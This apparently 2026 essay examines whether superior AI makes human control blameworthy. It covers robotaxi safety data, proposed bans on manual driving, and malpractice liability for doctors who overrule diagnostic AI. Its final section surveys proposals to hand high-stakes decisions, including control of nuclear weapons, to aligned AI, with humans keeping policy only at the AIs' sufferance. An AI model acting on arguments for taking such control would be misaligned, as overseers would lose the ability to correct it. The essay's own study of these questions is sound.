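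Sparrow had already made the comparison two years earlier, when the Australian news site InDaily (2015) quoted him as saying that "eventually, a human driver will be like a drunken robot" and reported his view that manual driving should in time become illegal. The same year, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted a ban, arguing that "you can't have a person driving a two-ton death machine", according to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?* (2015).

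The argument applies only to cars that need no supervision. Sparrow and Howard expected systems that rely on a human supervisor to be dangerous in ordinary use. The argument is also about what the law should allow, so someone could accept it without thinking badly of people who drive today.

*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* points out that most moral philosophers treat driving as a clear example of a risk that people may impose on others. If a theory of risk implied that driving was wrong, most would reject the theory before reconsidering driving.

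### Acceptable risk, liberty and safer manual cars

Defenders of human driving can reply that each driver's risk to others is small and no greater than it was before robotaxis existed. In 2024 the United States had 1.19 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, according to NHTSA. Waymo (2026), a robotaxi company and sister company of Google, says 220 million miles is more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, which makes a lifetime at most 880,000 miles. At the 2024 rate, there would be about one death for every 95 lifetimes of driving, and some of the dead would be the drivers themselves.

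Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, argue that once autonomous cars are significantly safer, the law should ban manually driven cars from regular traffic. They deny that the risk manual driving imposes on others is negligible, and use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to show that people do not accept risks of this size without compensation. Drivers arguably compensate one another now, since each endangers the rest and each gets to travel. Someone who kept driving after everyone else had switched would impose much more risk on others than others imposed on them.

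Müller and Gogoll also observe that countries usually forbid behaviour they consider unnecessarily risky, such as speeding. On that reasoning, human driving is acceptable today because people need it, and would stop being acceptable once they no longer did. Because many people enjoy driving, Müller and Gogoll end by proposing that a ban could be limited to regular traffic, leaving enthusiasts free to drive on private circuits.

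Dakota Digital Academy's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles* objects to such a duty on grounds of liberty, calling it an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that it is good to use a self-driving car would not be enough, because a duty makes every alternative wrong. The paper seems right about the burden of proof, but liberty is a weaker defence for driving than for smoking alone at home, because the harm principle allows restrictions that protect other people.

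The objection is much stronger where people have no alternative. Waymo runs a taxi service in a limited number of cities, and nobody sells a car that can drive itself everywhere. A farmer in Montana would have to stay at home to obey a duty to stop driving. Universal automation would also create new risks. HRI Podcast's *Autonomous Vehicles Future Transportation* (2019) mentions that hackers had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely. A single flaw of that kind could affect thousands of cars at once.

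An alternative to banning human driving is to make it safer. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids have argued that engineers should look for ways to make human driving more like robotic driving, as well as the reverse. New cars in the European Union must already have a system that helps drivers keep to the speed limit, though drivers can override it. If such systems made human drivers nearly as safe as self-driving cars, the case for a ban would largely disappear.

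Insurance claims suggest that better cars have so far closed only a little of the safety gap between human drivers and driverless cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. These figures imply that people driving the newer cars had only about 15–20% fewer claims than human drivers overall.

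### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer causing any injury. Three months earlier it had reported 94% fewer serious crashes over more than 220 million miles.

The figure for serious crashes is based on a small count. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of about 58. Chance could easily make a count of three somewhat higher or lower, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

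Waymo counts the crashes that it must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. It compares these with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes.

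The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It includes only the crashes in Waymo's reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless crashes. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

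| City | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Difference, according to Waymo | Difference in all police-reportable crashes, according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% | Not studied |
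| All | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% | −68% |

The Austin result in the IIHS study comes from a small sample. The gap in San Francisco is harder to dismiss, though the two columns count different kinds of crash. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the gap may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes people report to the police. If people in San Francisco report few minor collisions, human drivers there will look safer than they are.

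Both comparisons use the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so they may not describe a careful motorist. But drunk drivers are involved in only about 30% of American road deaths, so removing them would probably still leave a large gap. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which reduces injuries, but this can't explain much of the difference. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off were also 82% less common.

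The results may not apply elsewhere. None of Waymo's cities has much snow, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars stay on urban roads the company mapped in advance. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. IIHS considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) makes a different criticism, that streets have not become safer where Waymo operates. Traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. But in the places and years that IIHS studied, people drove about 4,400 miles for every driverless mile Waymo drove. Even a perfectly safe fleet that small would have had no visible effect on a city's injury or death totals.

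### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are too rare for Waymo to compare separately. At the 2024 national rate, 220 million miles of human driving would lead to about 2.6 deaths on average, and 271.3 million miles to about 3.2. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet has a lower rate than human drivers, a fleet with the human rate must have no more than a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

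*n* = ln 20 ÷ *r* ≈ 3.0 ÷ (1.19 per 100 million miles) ≈ 252 million miles

The required distance grows as human drivers become safer. NHTSA (2026) estimates a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which requires 272 million miles, just above Waymo's June total. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which requires 294 million miles.

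However, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes a crash involving a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona. A motorcycle ran into the back of the Waymo, another car then hit the motorcycle, and the rider died. Counting one death raises the required distance at the 2024 rate to about 399 million miles.

A columnist who once advised Waymo wrote that the company was apparently not at fault for this death. But Waymo's other comparisons don't take fault into account, so leaving the death out would be inconsistent. If it is included, the national rate is too strict a benchmark, because each death is counted only once in that rate, however many vehicles were involved. Waymo illustrates the problem with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles.

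The national average is also a poor guide to city streets. It includes fast rural roads, where collisions are more likely to be fatal, and freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Even among Waymo's cities, human drivers have nearly four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The figure of 252 million miles is therefore only a rough indication of scale, and passing it would not establish whether a fleet is safer than human drivers.

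In January 2026, the transport writer David Zipper published an article titled *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. When Waymo provided 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo now provides about 500,000 rides and drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would cover the 252 million miles needed in about 15 months. Premise 1 of the forecast, that AI decides measurably better, is well supported for injuries on city streets in a few warm places. The evidence on deaths is still thin, but probably won't be for much longer.

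### The dispute in 2026

Some writers already describe opposition to robotaxis as a cause of death. In Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026), the commentator John Stossel says politicians who delay the technology have "blood on their hands". *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (O'Malley, 2026) argues that people die unnecessarily every day that Britain fails to deploy them. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin blames a double standard. When a power cut knocked out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, stalled Waymos made the news although nobody was hurt. About 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers on an average day, and few of those deaths attract much attention.

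Many opponents of self-driving cars are trying to protect jobs. Luis Sepulveda, a New York state senator, has a bill that would require a human driver at the wheel of every vehicle for hire. He told Stossel that robotaxis could eliminate over 100,000 jobs almost overnight. In September the GMB, a British trade union, called for a slower rollout to allow time to plan for the effect on taxi and private hire drivers.

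City politicians have also objected to particular incidents. After the power cut, the San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood called for a hearing. In response to the deaths of animals hit by Waymo cars, another supervisor, Jackie Fielder, wants residents to be able to vote on whether autonomous cars may operate in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

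Another critic, Streetsblog USA, argues that being safer than human drivers is too low a standard, and that crash counts leave out robotaxis that block bike lanes or emergency vehicles. It also cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving without passengers than Uber and Lyft cars do. Public transport would be even safer than robotaxis, since drivers die at ten times the rate of transit passengers. If people should use the safest option available, as the drunk-robot argument implies, then many robotaxi passengers should take public transport instead.

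Individual victims seem to influence this dispute more than averages do, as they did in the campaign against drunk driving, and nobody can identify the people whom a robotaxi avoided hitting. Sepulveda denied that a human driver would be worse than a machine and cited a Waymo that had struck a child in California. According to *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026), the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and the child reportedly had minor injuries. Waymo's own simulation suggested that a human would probably have hit the child at a higher speed.

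People reacted similarly in London in June, when someone posted a photograph of a Waymo that had collided with a motorbike. O'Malley recounts in a July article on robotaxis and congestion that many people took it as proof that the cars did not belong on British streets.

Stossel, O'Malley and Slotkin all use moral language, but none condemns people for driving themselves. They blame politicians, unions and public prejudice for keeping robotaxis from people who want them. Stossel asks Sepulveda, "Shouldn't people have the choice?" Someone who supports robotaxis because people should be free to choose would probably resist a ban on human driving. The alliance supporting robotaxis could therefore split if campaigners began to stigmatise people who drive themselves.

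The public is even further from such a norm. In an early 2025 survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, and about six in ten said they would be afraid. People who are afraid to ride in self-driving cars are unlikely to condemn others for driving themselves.

### Blame when a person and a machine share control

Most automated driving still involves a human. In partly automated cars, software steers and brakes while the driver watches and takes over when necessary. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that the monotony of supervising wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

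*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, a 2020 paper by Edmond Awad and colleagues, tested how people assign blame when control of a car is shared. Participants read about crashes in which one driver was in control and another could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some cases, the first driver was driving safely until the second wrongly took over and killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who intervened more, whether human or machine. In other cases, the first driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it. Participants then blamed the machine less than the human.

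People therefore seem ready, even without a new norm, to blame a human who wrongly overrides a safe machine. But they also blame a human who lets a faulty machine continue. They can't expect drivers both to catch the software's mistakes and to defer to it every time, so a norm against human control would have to weaken the first expectation. People may also be harsher on machines than on humans, since participants in Peng Liu and Yong Du's experiments on human–automation cooperation blamed automation more than a human for causing a similar crash.

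In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her correctly, and the safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they only partly control.

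In 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. The human driver fled, and the public was angry mostly at Cruise, partly because regulators accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. But there was also no human in the robotaxi to blame. Cruise no longer runs robotaxis. IIHS notes that such crashes may not be typical of driverless cars but do add to public concern about them.

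### Restricting human driving without a ban

Insurance already charges drivers for some of the harm they do to others. Suppose a motorist's liability claims cost an insurer $1,000 a year on average, and a self-driving car's cost $100, roughly in line with Swiss Re's results. Ignoring overheads, the motorist would pay $900 a year more to keep driving than to use a self-driving car. That difference would persuade some people to switch, but the motorist's premium would be no higher than before. It might even fall, because self-driving cars on the road would avoid some collisions that the motorist would otherwise have caused.

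Human driving would become more expensive in absolute terms if the safest drivers switched to self-driving cars first, leaving insurers with a riskier group, or if juries awarded larger sums against people who had chosen to drive. Juries would be more likely to do that if they already thought driving was reckless, and insurers would pass the cost on to other human drivers. Insurance could therefore strengthen a moral norm against driving, but insurance alone would probably not stop most people from driving.

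Insurers have begun to charge less for automated driving. In January 2026 the American company Lemonade announced that it would roughly halve its rate per mile for Tesla owners while Tesla's supervised driving software was in control. The discount rewards drivers for delegating, but they must still supervise the software.

Restricting road access could have a stronger effect, because drivers can't pay to get around a closed road. In 2016 Madrona, a Seattle investment firm, proposed reserving lanes for autonomous vehicles on Interstate 5 between Seattle and Vancouver, and eventually giving them most of the highway. Washington State has not adopted the plan. In 2025 San Francisco began letting Waymo's cars use a part of Market Street closed to private cars. Taxis and some chauffeured cars can use it too, so the rule favours shared vehicles over private ones, whether or not a human is driving.

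No legislature seems to have seriously considered a ban on ordinary human driving. Bills such as Sepulveda's would restrict self-driving cars instead. If opinion turned against human driving, American law would give motorists little protection from a ban. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971) the Supreme Court required states to follow a fair procedure before suspending a driver's licence, because the driver may need it to earn a living. But in *Miller v. Reed* (1999) a federal appeals court held that the constitutional right to travel does not include a right to drive.

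Some enthusiasts want to create a legal right to drive before anyone threatens to take driving away. The writer Alex Roy founded the Human Driving Association in 2018 to campaign for it. Such a right would resemble England's conscience clause for vaccination. It would be harder to justify on safety grounds than an exemption for patients who want a human doctor, because people who drive themselves also put everyone else on the road at extra risk.

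## Medicine: blame for doctors who overrule an AI

Courts could penalise doctors for working without AI under existing law, whereas a legislature would have to pass a new law to stop people driving. A doctor who injures a patient by falling below the standard of care is liable for negligence, and that standard could come to include using an AI.

### When a precaution becomes a duty

The leading American case on new technology and negligence, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerned two tugs that lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed a forecast that had sent other tugs into shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, and the owners argued that they had followed the custom of their trade. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption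 of new and available devices".

Hand turned this kind of reasoning into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden (or cost) of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, *P* is the amount by which it lowers the probability.

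Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist working alone misses 4 bleeds in every 1,000 brain scans but would miss only 2 with an AI. Each missed bleed does $500,000 of harm, and the AI costs $30 a scan, including follow-up tests after false alarms. *B* is $30 and *P* × *L* is 0.002 × $500,000 = $1,000, so a hospital that did without the AI would be negligent. Going without it would be reasonable only if the AI cost more than $1,000 a scan or prevented fewer than 6 missed bleeds per 100,000 scans.

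A court could apply the same calculation to a single override. Suppose the AI flags a bleed, the radiologist sees nothing, and the chance of a bleed is then 2%. A follow-up scan that would catch it costs $400, while the expected harm from skipping the scan is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000. The radiologist could reasonably skip it only if the chance of a bleed were below 1 in 1,250. So when a test is cheap and the possible harm is large, doctors can rarely justify dismissing an AI's warning. But they can order the test without accepting the AI's diagnosis. If the AI recommended brain surgery, *B* would include the danger of an unnecessary operation, and a sceptical doctor would have a much better defence.

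Medicine has traditionally been an exception to Hand's rule about custom. Shachar, Baruch and King (2026), in *Encroachment on the Medical Profession*, describe how doctors controlled the limits of acceptable practice for much of US history. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, explain that American courts have usually asked whether a doctor used the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Under this test, a legal duty to use AI would follow the descriptive norm, arising only once most doctors used it.

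Some states have moved to asking what a reasonable physician would do, which could create the duty earlier. In a famous precedent, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple, cheap glaucoma test. Doctors did not routinely test people under 40, but the court cited *The T.J. Hooper* and decided that these two should have tested her anyway. Few courts have overruled medical custom so directly.

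### How liability could push doctors out of diagnosis

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, whose prediction about malpractice law is part of the original forecast, feared that after courts required machine diagnosis, hospitals might stop having doctors check it. At first a doctor and a machine may do better together than either alone, because they make different mistakes. As the machine improves, the doctor's overrides correct fewer errors, and a larger share of them introduce new ones. If 100 overrides correct 30 of the AI's mistakes but create 70 new ones, a hospital worried about lawsuits would tell its doctors to stop overriding the AI, and would then have little reason to pay them to check it.

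They thought this could eventually make diagnosis worse. Developers train new systems on records of past cases. If machines had made most of the diagnoses in those records, doctors would struggle to audit those diagnoses, particularly if they had lost the skill through lack of practice. They therefore wanted to change the law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

Their argument seems right about which way the pressure runs, but it depends heavily on how good the AI is. As long as a doctor with an AI does better than an AI alone, a hospital that removed the doctor would itself risk failing Hand's test. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists, only 20% agreed that an AI for detecting brain bleeds improved the quality of care. But 32% worried about their legal position when they overrode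 it, and 31% said its frequent false alarms made them second-guess themselves. At least some doctors evidently feel pressure to defer to a tool before they are convinced it helps.

### What mock juries do

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues have tested whether juries would punish doctors who overrule an AI. In their first study, published in *NEJM AI*, more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died.

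The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In two, the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two it had flagged it. For each of these pairs, the researchers told one group of participants how often the AI made errors. The results for the brain bleed included:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
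| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, error rate disclosed | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed, error rate not disclosed | 72.9% |

In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an Axios report, Bettelheim (2026) writes that 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the lung cancer, a larger share than when the AI had missed it. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards radiologists who had overruled it.

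Bernstein suggests that people often think AI is "magic" and never wrong, so learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to doctors who contradict it. This is probably only part of the explanation, because disclosing the error rate also helped radiologists when the AI had missed the bleed, and those participants already knew that it could be wrong. Perhaps they also used the rate to judge how difficult the scan was. If an AI rarely clears a scan by mistake, a bleed that it misses was probably hard to see.

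The group's second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, changed only the way the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about the same missed bleed, which an AI had again flagged. The radiologist read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read it once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. With about 140 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points.

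Both radiologists wrongly overruled the AI, with the same result for the patient. Participants therefore seem to have judged how carefully the radiologist checked, not just whether they overruled the AI. The 53% is also close to the 56% who sided with the patient when there was no AI, although the two studies asked slightly different questions. A second look may remove most of the extra blame, but it takes radiologists time.

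### When following the AI means departing from standard care

Some legal scholars had expected liability to discourage doctors from using AI, because courts favour standard care and a doctor who harmed a patient by following an AI's unusual advice would be exposed to liability. Richard Anderson, who runs the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, still warns of this danger in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026).

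Tobia and colleagues tested the idea in March 2020 on a representative sample of American adults. Participants read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with the help of an AI, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

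Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany in 2023 and 2024. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts where American courts use juries. The average ratings, with higher numbers meaning less blame, were:

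| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups were harshest on the doctor who rejected standard advice. These results contradict the scholars who thought liability would deter doctors from following AI, and they fit Bernstein's findings.

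Part of the low rating must be for giving five times the standard dose. Comparing the two doctors who gave the standard dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. Their treatment was identical and the patient came to harm in both cases, but one doctor followed the AI and the other overruled it. In 2020, Americans rated the doctor who followed the AI 1.22 points higher. In 2023 the difference was 0.42 points, and it was smaller still among Germans.

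Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The smaller gap in 2023 is weak evidence against this. The two studies worded the question differently, and the second study excluded nearly half of its American participants for not finishing or not paying attention. It also predates most of the AI systems people use today. In both studies, people blamed doctors for overruling an AI, but the results don't show that this blame is increasing.

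### Blame for a mistake or contempt for human judgment

People blamed radiologists for missed diagnoses long before AI. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an analysis of nearly 400,000 American malpractice cases over 30 years, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who explains that these cases are hard to defend because jurors can see an abnormality for themselves once someone has pointed it out, and they find it difficult to excuse a trained professional who missed it.

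This is hindsight bias, and an AI's warning probably makes it worse by proving that someone could have detected the abnormality at the time. A warning from a human colleague would prove the same thing. Bernstein's first study had no version in which a radiologist overruled a colleague, so the extra 17 points of blame may just reflect a belief that doctors should take a second opinion seriously, whether or not it comes from an AI.

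The participants also judged only decisions that had gone wrong. People who held human judgment in contempt would condemn even a doctor who overruled an AI and turned out to be right, or whose patient came to no harm, much as many people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. The participants were also judging whether the doctor had met a legal standard, not whether they would trust or like the doctor. The surveys on vaccination measured whether people would be unhappy about a relative marrying an unvaccinated person. Nobody seems to have asked a similar question about doctors who overrule AI.

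So the evidence supports a moral norm against carelessly dismissing an AI's warning, but the doctor still makes the final decision. This could grow into a broader norm against overriding, because people will mostly hear about the overrides that went wrong. Patients don't sue over correct overrides, so if a hospital's doctors were right in 90 of 100 overrides, a court might see only some of the ten that were wrong. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently record the AI's findings on the images, so a lawyer could easily show that the radiologist had a warning.

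### No court ruling yet

No court appears to have found a doctor negligent for failing to use AI. Experts told Bettelheim that few precedents exist on AI and malpractice in fields such as radiology, and Anderson has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI. The absence of rulings is limited evidence about legal risk, because most malpractice cases settle out of court and leave no public record. Berlin also found that lawsuits were following new imaging technology more quickly. The first suit over ultrasound came more than 10 years after its introduction, while the first over magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) came after four.

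The technology investor Reid Hoffman has suggested that failing to ask an AI for a second opinion could one day be malpractice. In response, The American Bazaar's *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did* argues that doctors are coming to be expected to use AI before there is evidence that it improves care. Normally, doctors adopt a technology after it has been proven to improve care, and it becomes standard only later.

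Developers can benefit from leaving doctors formally in charge. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama case in which a patient died after a screening tool had assessed him for heart abnormalities. The courts did not hold the software's developer liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A company that sells diagnostic AI may therefore want doctors to follow its advice nearly always but to keep the legal authority to reject it.

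### The American Medical Association's answer

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US doctors, wants to shift some of this liability away from doctors. Its issue brief of late October 2026 divides responsibility for AI among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors can't be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when they don't control much of how companies build the tools or how hospitals deploy them. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the brief also criticises indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that can make a customer cover a vendor's legal costs.

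In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws with three main elements:

- Doctors would be protected from liability when an AI injures a patient even though they used it as intended.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.
- Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular AI would be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

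The disclosure rule could help doctors who overrule an AI, since Bernstein's participants were more lenient once they knew the AI's error rate. The third proposal would give hospitals a reason not to make AI compulsory. But the liability shield could weaken human control. It would protect a doctor who followed a bad recommendation, but a doctor who rejected a good one would still face an ordinary malpractice claim, because the injury would come from the doctor's own decision. Doctors in doubt would then be safest following the AI.

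The AMA presumably doesn't intend this. In its August 2026 framework, it insisted that doctors must remain central to patient care, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). To fit that aim, the shield would have to cover doctors who overrule an AI after a careful check, such as a radiologist who reads the scan twice.

### Removing physician review

Other policies could take doctors out of some decisions. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reported in May 2026 that a controversial policy experiment in Utah was already challenging the idea that AI won't replace doctors. It also described growing warnings that unsupervised AI care is going unchecked and raises serious legal concerns.

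A state could remove physician review in stages. In a hypothetical scheme, a physician would have to approve every prescription an AI wrote for its first 100 patients, review its decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check only an occasional sample. Human review would mainly be a trial period, and most of it would end if the AI performed well.

A trial that short would reveal little about rare mistakes. After 100 prescriptions without a serious mistake, we could be 95% confident only that the AI's rate of such mistakes was below about 3% (3.0 ÷ 100, the formula used earlier for robotaxi deaths). After 500, the limit would be 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne creams, but it would be far too high for chemotherapy.

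By the final stage, most patients would have no doctor who could overrule the AI, so there would be no doctor to blame for overruling it. Human control would end without any stigma against the people who used to exercise it, as happened with lift operators. Patients could presumably still visit a doctor for an opinion, and the main things discouraging them would be cost and inconvenience.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license companies whose AI can diagnose and treat patients without a human supervising each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that under the institute's model law, a company would get a provisional licence for two years, then qualify for a full one if its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Legislators in Idaho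 and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the law in 2026, but neither state passed one.

Such a law would initially use human doctors as the minimum standard for AI. If licensed systems then did much better, patients' lawyers could use official performance data to argue that a reasonable doctor should have consulted one. But some legislators are moving the other way. *Can AI Replace Doctors?* (Cristante, 2026) reports that Arizona passed a law in 2025 affirming that an algorithm will not have the final say on medical decisions. The public outcry behind the law was about health systems using AI, not about doctors refusing to use it.

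## The dispute over handing society's decisions to superintelligent AI

A state that licensed an AI to treat patients would still decide how good the treatment had to be. Some people who build or study AI think AI should eventually make that kind of decision too. A handover is the deliberate transfer of society's highest-stakes decisions to AI. Its supporters mostly have in mind superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any human. If refusing a handover came to seem wrong, the norm against human control would extend from cars and brain scans to war, law and the distribution of wealth.

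Supporting a handover is different from wanting AI to replace humanity. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, separates the two in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander uses "successionism" for the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of Earth even at the expense of human interests, and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverists put human interests first but think aligned AIs (those whose goals match what people want) might serve these interests best by being in control, which Alexander finds plausible.

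### How much control AI would get

Alexander describes five versions of handover, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the God version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo (2026) thinks Alexander favours this version. In *Handing over humanity*, she quotes the prompt he would give the AI: "please arrange the world as you see fit".

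AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes something more limited. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, and humanity delays building it until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander, who wrote a small part of it, explains the handover in his own words in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. An American president would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

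The AIs that receive this power are about as capable as the most brilliant humans, so they are not yet superintelligent. Alexander argues that they can be trusted with it because nuclear war and broken treaties come from people doing bad things, which a fully aligned AI could stop. But whoever controls the weapons can probably also overrule whoever controls policy. Humans would keep control of policy only because fully aligned AIs would, in Alexander's words, "continue to let" them.

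The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to make most high-stakes decisions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) suggests this could happen without a single dramatic transfer. One way is to give political rights to digital minds, meaning AIs with experiences and interests of their own. There could be so many of them that they would eventually make nearly all decisions.

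### The case for handover

Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution is not guided by morality and gave humans only a limited degree of each virtue, whereas developers can build AI with moral aims from the start. Greater intelligence would help with problems such as dividing the resources of space, or stopping small groups from using new technology to threaten civilisations. Some of these decisions might also have to be made faster than any human could manage.

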